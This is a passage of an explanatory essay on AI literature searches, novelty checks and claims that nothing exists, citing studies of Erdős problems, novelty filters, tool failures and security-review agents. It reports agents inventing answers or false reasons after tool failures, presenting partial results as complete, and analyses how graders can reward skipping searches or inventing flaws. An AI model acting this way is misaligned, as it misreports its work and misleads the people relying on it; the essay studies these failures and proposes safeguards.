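The claim became stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote of ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he hadn't known about. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post soon came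 down and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. Weil had changed "listed as open" to "unsolved", which turned a report that a search had found no solution into a claim that none existed.

#### How the solutions stayed hidden

GPT-5's finds show several ways in which a published result can escape people who are looking for it:

- Erdős posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper with many other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, and a person would have to sort through them to find the few that concern this problem.
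- A 1984 paper solves problem 515 by proving a more general theorem in different vocabulary. It mentions neither Erdős nor the problem.
- A 1961 paper answers problem 1043 in a brief comment between two theorems. Even the standard database of mathematical reviews overlooked the comment, and most of the proof is in an earlier paper in German.

Sometimes the published result also needs a further step. Problem 750 concerns networks of points in which some pairs are linked, and part of it requires a large set of points with no links between them. A 1982 paper gives a large set that splits into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group contains at least half of that set, which is big enough for this part of the problem. GPT-5 supplied this step itself while searching.

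An answer can even be published before the question is posed. A counterexample to Erdős's Problem 707 was in print decades before he posed the problem, so a search starting from the problem's date would have missed it.

Authors can overlook their own work too. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems a challenge called First Proof, using results they had proved but not yet published. They first tested the problems on language models to check that no answers were in circulation. Scientific American reports that a partial proof of one problem soon turned up in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the mathematician who had contributed it.

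#### From 700 problems to five

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia's own checker passed 212 of its answers. Human reviewers could not settle 12 of these, for example because the question was too open-ended. They judged 137 of the other 200 wrong and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, which left 13 correct answers to the problems he meant.

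Eight of those 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of these solutions itself. For the other three problems, it produced its own solution, and people later discovered an earlier one. The remaining five answers seemed new, though four solved only part of a problem or followed quickly from known results.

At one point, nine answers appeared to be new. That number fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature and compared each problem's wording with what Erdős had meant. Feng and colleagues found this harder and slower than checking the proofs, and they call their final count "at best, an upper bound on novelty". Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, published months later, reports four new solutions and nine old ones, which suggests that someone had found another earlier solution.

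The study also allows a rough estimate of how good GPT-5's search was. By the end of October, Bloom's list had reached the numbers of all eight already solved problems. If those problems were on the list when GPT-5 searched it, GPT-5 found at most 10 of 18 published solutions, or about 56%.

Suppose someone has a new AI solution to an obscure Erdős problem. Of the eight problems that Aletheia solved by its own argument, three had been solved before, so a prior of 40% that an earlier solution exists is reasonable. An empty search with a sensitivity of 55% lowers this to

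0.4 × 0.45 / (0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6) ≈ 0.23

Both inputs come from very small samples, and newer models probably search better. But a nearly one in four chance of being wrong is too high to announce that the solution is the first.

A solution to a famous problem would attract attention, so the fact that no specialist has heard of one is much better evidence that none exists than it would be for an obscure problem. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. In August 2026, Bloom selected 68 open problems for a benchmark by Epoch AI, choosing ones he considered important and difficult. The claim that nobody had solved them rests on the many specialists who would have noticed a solution.

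#### What counts as the same result?

People who have read both texts can still disagree about whether the earlier one contains the later result. Sawhney and Sellke counted problem 515 as already solved because its answer follows from the 1984 theorem, but Feng and colleagues counted problem 652 as newly solved although its answer also follows immediately from published results. The difference seems to be whether the earlier authors had done nearly all the work or only provided the tools, which is a matter of degree. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese mathematics competition.

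A computer-checked proof can establish that an answer is correct, but not that nobody found it earlier. Researchers have to search for earlier work, and they have to state what would count as earlier work before they start, just as they fix an equivalence margin before a trial. Otherwise they can dismiss every near match by pointing to some small difference.

### How can others check a literature search?

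Since October 2025, Bloom, Terence Tao and others have been posting failed AI literature searches on the pages of individual Erdős problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a post a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. It is much weaker than the certificates for Lam's problem, because a program can verify every step of those, while a reader can only repeat a search and judge whether it was a good one.

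To repeat a search, the reader needs a record of it. For each database, the record should include the exact query, the date, any filters and the number of results. It should also explain why the searcher rejected the closest papers, because the searcher may have found a relevant paper and misread it. For an AI search, the record should include the model, its instructions and whether it could open full texts. Medical researchers who write systematic reviews already publish much of this information.

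#### Following citations

Keyword searches miss papers that use different words for the same idea, but citations can still connect those papers. A searcher starts from a clearly relevant paper, checks its references and the later works that cite it, and then does the same for each relevant work they find.

Following citations backwards from the 1961 paper on problem 1043 leads straight to the German one. Problem 515 is harder because the paper that solves it does not mention Erdős. A 256-page survey from 2018 mentions the connection on page 27, so someone could have followed citations forwards from Erdős's problem to the survey, then backwards to the solution. Following citations fails when two groups have never heard of each other, so it works best alongside searches in several vocabularies.

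#### Testing the search on known papers

A search can have positive controls too. Suppose a researcher takes 20 relevant papers from a survey's reference list and checks how many the search retrieves. If it retrieves 17, its estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 97%. If the researcher initially put the probability that an earlier paper exists at 30%, a search that found none would lower it to about 6%.

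The researcher must not have used those 20 papers to choose the search terms, or the test will be too easy. Even then, papers that appear in surveys are easier to find than a remark in an unrelated article. If the search's sensitivity for such remarks is only 40%, the same empty search leaves a probability of about 20% that someone has done it before. Two people who search separately can also use capture–recapture to estimate how much they both missed.

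#### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar task when a court orders a company to hand over all documents relevant to a case. They use software to select documents that are probably relevant and discard the rest. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count how many are relevant.

Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. The software selects 8,000, of which 6,000 are relevant, and discards 92,000. The lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find six relevant ones, or 0.4%. Scaled up to the whole pile, this gives

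0.004 × 92,000 = 368

missed documents. The search's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is therefore about 6,000/6,368, or 94%. Because six is a small number, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 135 to 800, which puts recall between 88% and 98%.

The percentage of discarded documents that are relevant can be misleading without the numbers of relevant documents found and missed. If the software had found only 100 relevant documents, the same 0.4% would mean a recall of 100/468, or 21%.

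The test has a more serious weakness when it is used to check a claim of novelty. Lawyers can usually accept a recall of 94%, but one missed paper is enough to refute "nobody has done this before". If the discarded pile contains exactly one such paper, a random sample of 1,500 has only a 1.6% chance of including it. The test can show that a search is generally bad at finding relevant work, but it can't rule out a single decisive paper in the discarded pile, and it gives no information about papers that were never in the database.

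### How well do AI systems judge novelty?

Researchers now ask AI models whether their ideas are new, and automated research systems use similar checks to decide which of their own ideas to pursue. These checks sometimes accept copies of old work as new and sometimes reject ideas that are original.

#### Old work that looks new

In an earlier study, experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than proposals by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told experts to presume that each document copied earlier work and to look for the source. Thirteen experts examined 50 AI-written documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from the earlier study's program, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other 14 were examples that other researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

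The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the document's method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant it had borrowed a significant part from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm the match. Twelve documents, or 24%, had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. The share was 36% when including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

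One of the published examples proposed a "resonance graph", a new name for the "weighted adjacency matrix" in an existing paper. Reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the overlap.

Telling experts to presume copying may have made them too harsh, and the researchers who wrote the source papers did lower four scores by two points or more. The experts examined no proposals written by people, so it is unclear whether the AI copied more than a doctoral student would. The model is also from 2024. But anyone can check each confirmed match by reading two documents.

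The program's own novelty filter removed only about 1% of proposals. To see why such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When a model received both the proposal and its source, it recognised the copying 89% of the time. When it had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Two other tools, OpenScholar and Turnitin, detected copying in none of the 36 proposals they were tested on. The search was therefore the main weakness, and Gupta and Pruthi call for better ways to find candidate sources.

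#### New work that looks old

A novelty check that rejects every idea will catch every copy, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven checks on both old and new ideas.

For the old ideas, Liu and colleagues had an AI model turn each of 95 recent papers into four disguised proposals, ranging from a light rewording to a complete restructuring. Each check compared these 380 proposals with a short list of papers that included the source, and then with the same list after the source was removed. For the new ideas, a model generated 3,000 proposals from papers published in 2025. The researchers drew 400 from those with at least one contribution that appeared in papers after March 2026 and none that appeared in the related papers before then. A good check should pass these 400, since other researchers later did part of the work.

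| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the source removed (of 380) | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov (the proposed fix) | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

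Most checks that caught the copies also rejected many new ideas, and the two that never rejected a new idea caught few copies or none. CoI-Agent was a clear exception. The filter by Si and colleagues comes from the research program that Gupta and Pruthi studied, where it removed about 1% of proposals. In this test it rejected nearly everything, probably because a newer model did the judging and the papers it received were already close to the proposal.

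The proposed fix, ClaimNov, judges the parts of a proposal separately. A model first extracts the proposal's main claims, usually two or three. For each claim, ClaimNov retrieves the most similar claims from earlier papers, and a model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A stronger model then reads all the ratings and decides whether the proposal as a whole is old. Without the ratings, the same model rejected 11.8% of the new ideas as old, instead of 1.5%.

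This also helps with proposals that mix old and new. Liu and colleagues added one contribution from an existing paper to each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov passed 91 of them, and CoI-Agent passed 76. Most good research builds on something known, so a check that rejects a proposal for one old part would reject too much good research.

On whole proposals, the advantage over CoI-Agent is too small to be statistically clear. More importantly, every check used a fixed list of at most a few hundred papers, and for the disguised papers the list included the source. The test therefore measures how well a system compares papers but leaves out the search, where the systems Gupta and Pruthi tested mostly failed.

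#### Right judgements in unclear answers

A model can also reach the right conclusion and then obscure it. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the models' searches, so the questions should have looked open.

Each model answered twice, in separate sessions. In one, it answered a researcher's normal request to find out whether anyone had studied the question. In the other, it received the papers it had found for its normal answer and had to judge, yes or no, whether anyone had. Two other AI models labelled each normal answer as a claim that the question had been studied, a claim that it was open, or a hedge.

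| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Stated this plainly in a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

The normal answers rarely said that the question had been fully studied. They usually acknowledged that it was open but said that related papers had covered most of it. For example, GPT-6 Sol answered one question with "Yes—substantially", citing a paper that had tested different privacy settings and used much more data about each person. In a separate judgement, it said that nobody had studied the question.

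Some hedging is sensible, because an open question can still differ very little from earlier work. But the models often exaggerated how close that work was. In 43 cases they described a cited paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one main part, and a separate check found 34 of these descriptions wrong. When the models checked the same papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions.

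Zyskind's fix puts those better judgements into a template. The answer starts with the model's yes-or-no judgement, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's separate check of that paper. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Just telling models to put their judgement first helped much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound half answered.

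A plainly worded answer can still be wrong if the search behind it missed a relevant paper. In another test, Zyskind gave Astra questions that published papers had already answered, but left those papers out of the list it received. For 14 of the questions, Astra also could not recall the missing paper from its training. It recognised only three of these 14 as studied, and the template would have stated its 11 wrong judgements clearly and confidently.

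It is also unclear how much the hedging harms research. Zyskind used AI models as stand-ins for researchers reading the answers. The models recommended explaining what the project added 84% of the time after an unclear answer, compared with 23% after a plain one. They recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. Nobody has tested this with real researchers.

### Trying to refute your own claim

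The experts who found the copied proposals started by assuming that a source existed, and authors can check their own work the same way. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, built this approach into a system that helps write machine-learning papers. Its literature agent treats the central claim as already known and searches for the evidence. It then marks the claim as open, partly known, known, or known in an equivalent form. If the claim is known, the system has to change the contribution or show that the earlier result does not cover it. Abdelmoneum and colleagues warn that the system can still miss earlier work, and they have not measured how much the sceptical approach helps.

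The search should also use terms other than the paper's own. Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had proved a theorem about "ratio covers". When given the statement and asked for similar results, GPT-5 pointed out that researchers in optimisation had studied nearly the same objects since 2000 under the name "approximate Pareto sets". The theorem was still new, because it gave a stronger bound for convex sets, and the connection led the team to extend it. Searching for earlier work can therefore improve a paper even when the result turns out to be new.

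It helps to ask a model about the literature separately from asking it to solve the problem. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 to solve a question about error-correcting codes that they had wondered about for years. After several wrong attempts, it gave an elegant proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer almost three years earlier, using the same proof as GPT-5. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro for information about the question in a fresh session, it named Alon's paper. A model may reproduce a proof from its training without mentioning the source, so authors need to search the literature again after getting a result.

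#### What can the authors write?

Adding "to the best of our knowledge" to a claim does not improve the search behind it. On Christmas Day 2025, the student Kevin Barreto used those words when he posted an AI solution to Erdős problem 333 as the first of its kind. Within hours, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

Tao used the same phrase in January 2026 for an AI solution to problem 728, but he added that people had found similar results with similar methods. He also specified that the solution was for the version of the problem that the website's community had reconstructed. Readers could therefore see what the claim covered and how close earlier work had come.

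A claim that nobody has made progress on a problem needs even more care than a claim that the problem is open, because one earlier paper with a useful idea refutes it, even if that paper solved nothing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results and wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that mathematicians soon pointed to papers from 2016 and 2019 containing key ideas behind two of the results. OpenAI changed the sentence.

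A finite search supports a statement about what that search found, with its scope and date. For example, authors could write: "On 3 December 2026 we searched two databases with the queries in the appendix and followed citations from four papers. The search retrieved 17 of 20 known papers on the topic. We found no proof for all n; the closest result covers even n." They could add that they believe their proof is the first, as long as readers can distinguish this belief from the search that supports it.

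## What do AI assistants do when they find nothing?

When an AI assistant searches for something and finds nothing, it sometimes claims that the thing does not exist. An untrue or unsupported report that nothing is wrong or nothing exists gives *false reassurance* to people who believe it.

### How "I found none" becomes "there is none"

The essay *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes an agent that searched a group's chat messages to find out whether an event had taken place. It found nothing and told its user that the event never happened, but the event was real. One query had put a person's display name in a field that needed an ID, and the chat service returned an empty list instead of an error. Another query produced so much output that it went into a separate file, which the agent never opened. The agent had run a control query to confirm that the search worked, but that query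 did not use the faulty filter, so it could not reveal the fault.

An agent can also stop too early. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee et al., 2026) describes a question about which US airports had improved their punctuality ranking. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held the data, but gave up when it could not open it. Another agent came across the same data, kept searching other sources and got part of the answer. GPT-5 Pro did report that it could not open the file. Otherwise, a reader might have concluded that the data did not exist.

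An assistant can write "there is no such message" after a thorough search, after a failed query, or without reading the file, and readers can't tell from the wording which happened. False alarms are easier to catch. If an assistant reports a duplicate paragraph at line 240, anyone can open the file and check that line, but if it wrongly reports that there are no duplicates, readers can only find the mistake by searching again.

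### Tools that fail without an error message

Assistants usually search with tools, such as a database query or a web search. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when a tool returns nothing usable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up values such as an account balance or a stock level, and the tool failed every time.

When the tool returned an error, the model gave no dishonest answers under the study's main prompt. When the tool returned a success message with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. In these answers, the model either asserted something the tool had not returned or invented a reason for declining, such as a privacy policy. After an empty result, 8.1% of answers were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues also counted an answer as dishonest if the model treated missing data as zero or "none",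 because this reports a failed lookup as an absence.

Adding one sentence to the prompt cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. The sentence required the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering.

Incomplete results may be harder for AI agents to handle than explicit errors. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four AI agents working on 30 tasks with files, databases and web services. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents usually reported the failure, and 15.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs did. For example, an agent that received half the rows of a sales table reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the rate for incomplete results, because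 in 84 of the about 300 runs there was nothing to remove and the agent received complete data.

The agents rarely suspected anything. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

In the test by Sethi and colleagues, by contrast, cut-off responses led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time. The models and tasks differed, but the kind of gap probably matters too. The responses in that test ended before the value the model needed, so the model could detect that it was missing. But when a sales table is cut in half, what remains looks like a complete, shorter table. Searching it for a customer in the missing half would find nothing, and the result wouldn't indicate that there were more rows to check.

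Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the agent's answers with what its tools had returned, which reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of all runs. But a comparison like this would probably miss the error in the $32,000 total, because that total was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received. To catch the error, the monitor would also need the table's full row count.

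Tools used in real research have similar gaps. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biological databases that agents can search through a shared platform. The researchers confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, but they had chosen cases where they suspected a fault, so this is not a general failure rate. In 77 of the 91, the information went missing in the database's programming interface or in the code connecting it to the agent. One interface capped the number of results, and the agent presented the capped list as complete. The researchers noticed that the agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often not silent ones.

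### Search agents when the answer is missing

A web search nearly always returns results, even when no page answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested whether agents would behave better if the search tool reported that it had found nothing. They took 557 questions whose answers were in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, then removed the passages with the answers. An agent that relied only on the search should then have answered "unknown".

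The ordinary search tool returned the best remaining passages, and most agents answered anyway. About 65% of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage. The researchers then either replaced the passages with various messages or kept the passages and put a warning before them. The table shows how often three of the seven agents answered "unknown", averaged over two sets of questions.

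| What the search tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 14% | 28% | 2% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 18% | 29% | 2% |
| Only a code meaning "no result" | 90% | 50% | 4% |
| An empty list | 91% | 49% | 3% |
| The code and an explanation | 94% | 57% | 3% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% | 5% |

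Sonnet 5.5 and the stronger Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the messages and answered from memory. After the message with an explanation, they answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 43% incorrectly, by a strict automatic count. The developer's instructions in the system prompt worked better on them but raised their share of "unknown" answers to only 17%.

Chandradevan and colleagues measured false answers, not false claims of absence. Every question had an answer somewhere, so an agent could correctly reply "unknown" but not "there is no such person." Their results still suggest a risk for claims of absence, because an agent that accepts the message "no reliable results" will also accept it when the search tool is wrong.

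In the main experiment, the tool was told when the answer was missing, but a real tool would have to guess. The most sensitive method tested used a language model to reject irrelevant passages. On questions that required combining two articles, Haiku received at least one "no result" message for 93% of the unanswerable questions, but also for 52% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 54% to 45%.

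#### Questions that have no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with and without a search tool, on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary information. Searching raised the share of answerable questions that the models answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they recognised as unanswerable from 54.7% to 47.7%.

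The cause seems to be what a search returns. People write far more about what is known than about what is unknown or does not exist. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents gave any sign that there was no answer. Six of the models declined to answer at least 89% of the time when all the relevant documents gave such a sign, but the models declined less than 20% of the time when all the relevant documents seemed to support some answer. Some of this difference may arise because questions with well-documented problems are easier to recognise.

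When the models were told that declining was acceptable, the share of unanswerable questions they recognised rose by ten points, but they gave slightly fewer correct answers. These models are old, but the imbalance in what people write will affect newer ones too. For instance, an assistant that checks whether a method has ever failed will find few reports of failure, partly because researchers publish few.

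#### Knowing when a list is complete

Every complete list implies that nothing else belongs on it, which is a claim of absence. Many of the 900 prompts in DeepSearchQA require such a list, for example all countries of a certain size with a certain vaccination rate. The agent has to decide when to stop searching without being told whether it has found everything. Gupta and colleagues describe this as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist."

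The best agent, Google's Gemini Deep Research, gave exactly the right answer to 66% of the prompts. For another 10%, it found every correct item but added wrong ones, and for a further 10%, it found no correct items. For the remaining 14% or so, it found some correct items but missed others. An agent can miss an item because it stops searching too early, or because it finds the item and wrongly rejects it.

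These scores are about a year old, and newer agents probably do better. The benchmark also does not show how often agents wrongly denied that an answer existed, because it groups such denials with other wrong answers.

### Security reviews that find nothing

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), two security engineers at Airbnb, measured how often AI reviewers overlook vulnerabilities that the company had already confirmed and fixed. In one test, the models reviewed 40 pull requests (proposed code changes) that had each introduced a vulnerability. In the other, they searched 49 snapshots of code taken just before a fix. The researchers did not tell the models that there was anything to find.

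| Model | Found the flaw in the pull request | Missed it and reported nothing at all | Found the flaw in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | about 35% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | about 50% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | about 70% | 36.7% |

The middle column estimates how often each model in effect passed a flawed change as clean. It combines the number of flaws each model missed with the share of those misses where the report was empty. All the figures come from single runs on one company's code, and newer models may do better.

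Suppose 10% of a company's pull requests introduce a vulnerability, and the models always return an empty report for sound code. An empty report from GPT-5.5 would lower the probability of a vulnerability from 10% to about 4%, and one from Opus 4.7 only to about 7%. Empty reports would be even weaker evidence if the models sometimes reported vulnerabilities in sound code.

The empty reports had several causes. Opus 4.7 opened no files for 12 of the 40 pull requests, mostly small edits such as a single new parameter, and reviewed only the changed lines. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes found a permission check on a neighbouring function and treated it as covering the function under review, much as Mythos wrongly relied on a related check in curl. In three of the snapshots, GPT-5.5 read the file that contained a well-known dangerous function call and reported nothing.

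The instructions contributed too. For pull requests, the models were told to miss theoretical problems rather than raise false alarms, and to leave out anything they were less than 70% confident about. This is a reasonable way to avoid annoying developers, but it means an empty report shows only that the model found nothing it was confident about. A developer who sees no comments may take the change to be safe. A separate list of unconfirmed suspicions would let developers tell whether the model suspected nothing or left its suspicions out.

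In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He concedes that an unsure human will typically admit it, but a model "may silently produce an approval". He proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, and training them to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right.

Requiring agents to agree would help catch many of Airbnb's flaws, since the three models often missed different ones. But all three consistently missed four kinds, including errors in business rules and known vulnerabilities in outside libraries, so they would have agreed to approve changes with those flaws.

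#### Confidence in insecure code

Confidence estimates have also been poor, at least in older models. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write programs and then estimate the probability that each was secure. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the programs it rates 80% likely to be secure are secure.

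The researchers counted how often a model gave code at least an 80% chance of being correct and the code then failed their tests. For short, self-contained programs, this happened in 18% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. For patches to real software projects, it happened in 70% to 83%. In another comparison in the paper, the figures for short programs were 9% to 17%, which makes the gap wider.

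These figures exaggerate the danger because Siddiq and colleagues counted code as secure only if it also worked. A program that crashed on an ordinary test counted as insecure even if nobody could attack it. For the short programs, they also told the models to assume that the code worked when estimating its security, then marked the models wrong if the code did not work. Calibration on these programs improved when the researchers left out code that failed its ordinary tests. So the study is good evidence that the models were overconfident about their own code, but weaker evidence about how often they rated an exploitable program as safe.

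### Readers who stop looking

A false "nothing found" does less harm if someone checks it, but an AI assistant can make people less likely to check. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. According to Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's summary, those with the assistant introduced more security bugs and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

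The assistant used an OpenAI model from 2022, so the result about code quality is now mainly of historical interest. The finding about misplaced trust may stay relevant longer, because it concerns people as well as the model. A related experiment, *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023), found little effect on security. Students with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one.

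People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They also gave up on each picture sooner when tools were rare.

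Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses came from hasty key presses, because most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But in 2009 Wolfe's group found that people often missed rare targets in more realistic luggage images even when they could correct themselves.

Suppose an AI reviewer passes 1,000 changes, ten of which contain a flaw, and a person rechecks all of them. If people missed flaws in code as often as the volunteers missed rare tools, the person would overlook three of the ten. Reading code differs from scanning pictures, so the real figure could be higher or lower. But a better AI reviewer would make flaws rarer among the changes it passes, which could make the person rechecking them less reliable.

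A team can counter this by planting flaws in some of the changes, just as airports insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays. The reader then finds something more often, and the team learns how many flaws the reader misses.

### What should a report of absence contain?

Suppose an assistant writes: "The payments service has no SQL injection vulnerabilities." In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text that the database then runs as a command. The sentence does not reveal which version the assistant searched, how it searched or what it skipped. A better report would be:

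> "On 4 December 2026, I searched version 4.2 of the payments service for SQL injection and found none. I traced user input through all 212 files that build database queries. I did not check the stored procedures or outside libraries. In a test on copies of the same files, this method found 10 of 12 planted flaws. A request that changes the structure of any database query would prove this result wrong."

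Each part gives the reader something to use or check:

- **Scope.** The report covers one kind of flaw in one version of one service, so a reader with version 4.3 knows that it needs another search.
- **Coverage.** Someone can now search the stored procedures and libraries. Failed queries, unopened files and cut-off results belong here too.
- **Method.** Another person can repeat the search or spot a weakness in it. The full record should hold the same details as for a literature search, plus the number of runs.
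- **Positive controls.** The planted flaws have to go through the same steps and filters as the real search.
- **Estimated sensitivity.** Finding 10 of 12 suggests a sensitivity of 83%, but with so few planted flaws, anything from about 52% to 98% is plausible.
- **Date.** Researchers may have discovered new forms of attack since the search.
- **What would refute it.** As with claims of novelty, the author should fix this in advance.

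The essay about the chat messages includes a small example of a good control. In its test data of four messages, a search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on January 3 finds nothing. The control is a search for "beta" with the same channel and date, which must find the one message that matches. If the date filter were broken and matched nothing, the control would fail and reveal the fault. A search for "beta" without the filters would still succeed, so it would miss the fault.

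A reader may look only at the first sentence of a report, so that sentence should include the most important limits of the search. "I found no SQL injection in version 4.2, but did not check the stored procedures" is short enough for a chat message, and the other details can go in an attached record.

An assistant that cannot finish a search can still give a useful partial report. *AgentAbstain* (2026) sets out rules for judging agents whose tools have failed. An agent passes if it reports the failure and does not claim a reliable result, or if it clearly labels which parts of its output cannot be verified. It fails if it works around the problem and presents the result as complete.

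A model can also write all seven parts without having done the work. Software should therefore automatically log what it can, such as the queries, the files the assistant opened and the number of results it left unread. In the four-message example, a separate program reads this log and rejects any claim of absence based on a search that cut off its results, as well as any empty result without a matching control. A person still has to judge whether the planted flaws were realistic and whether the scope fits the question asked, because a program can't.

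## How can an AI system be rewarded for reporting an absence correctly?

Developers could train an assistant to search properly before it reports that nothing is there. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This works well if the grader can recognise a good answer. A grader can run an exploit to see whether it works, but "I found no vulnerabilities" looks the same whether the model searched for six hours or not at all. If both reports earn the same reward, training favours the one that took less work.

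### When does searching pay?

Suppose a program has a flaw with probability p. An agent can search for it using resources worth c, such as computing time, and finds it with probability s if it is there. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its report looks correct to the grader. If the agent reports no flaw when there is one, the grader notices with probability d, in which case the agent receives nothing.

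An agent that never searches and always reports "no flaw" earns on average

1 − p·d

An agent that searches loses the reward only if it misses the flaw and the grader notices, but it also bears the cost:

1 − p(1 − s)d − c

The second amount is larger only if

p·s·d > c

With p = 0.3, s = 0.8 and c = 0.1, searching is not worthwhile if the grader notices 20% of missed flaws (d = 0.2), because p·s·d is 0.048, which is less than c. If the grader notices 80%, p·s·d rises to 0.192 and searching becomes worthwhile.

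| Missed flaws the grader notices (d) | Average reward without searching | Average reward with searching |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The break-even point is about 42%. Below it, training pushes the agent to report "no flaw" every time without searching, and 30% of those reports are false. If the agent searched, only about 8% of its "no flaw" reports would be false.

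### Paying only for findings

A developer might give an agent a reward of 1 for each reported flaw that the grader accepts, and nothing for a report of no flaws. An agent that finds no flaws then gets nothing for saying so, but can expect a positive reward for inventing them unless the grader rejects every invention. A penalty for rejected flaws reduces this incentive. If the penalty is 1, inventing flaws raises the agent's expected reward only when the grader accepts more than half of them.

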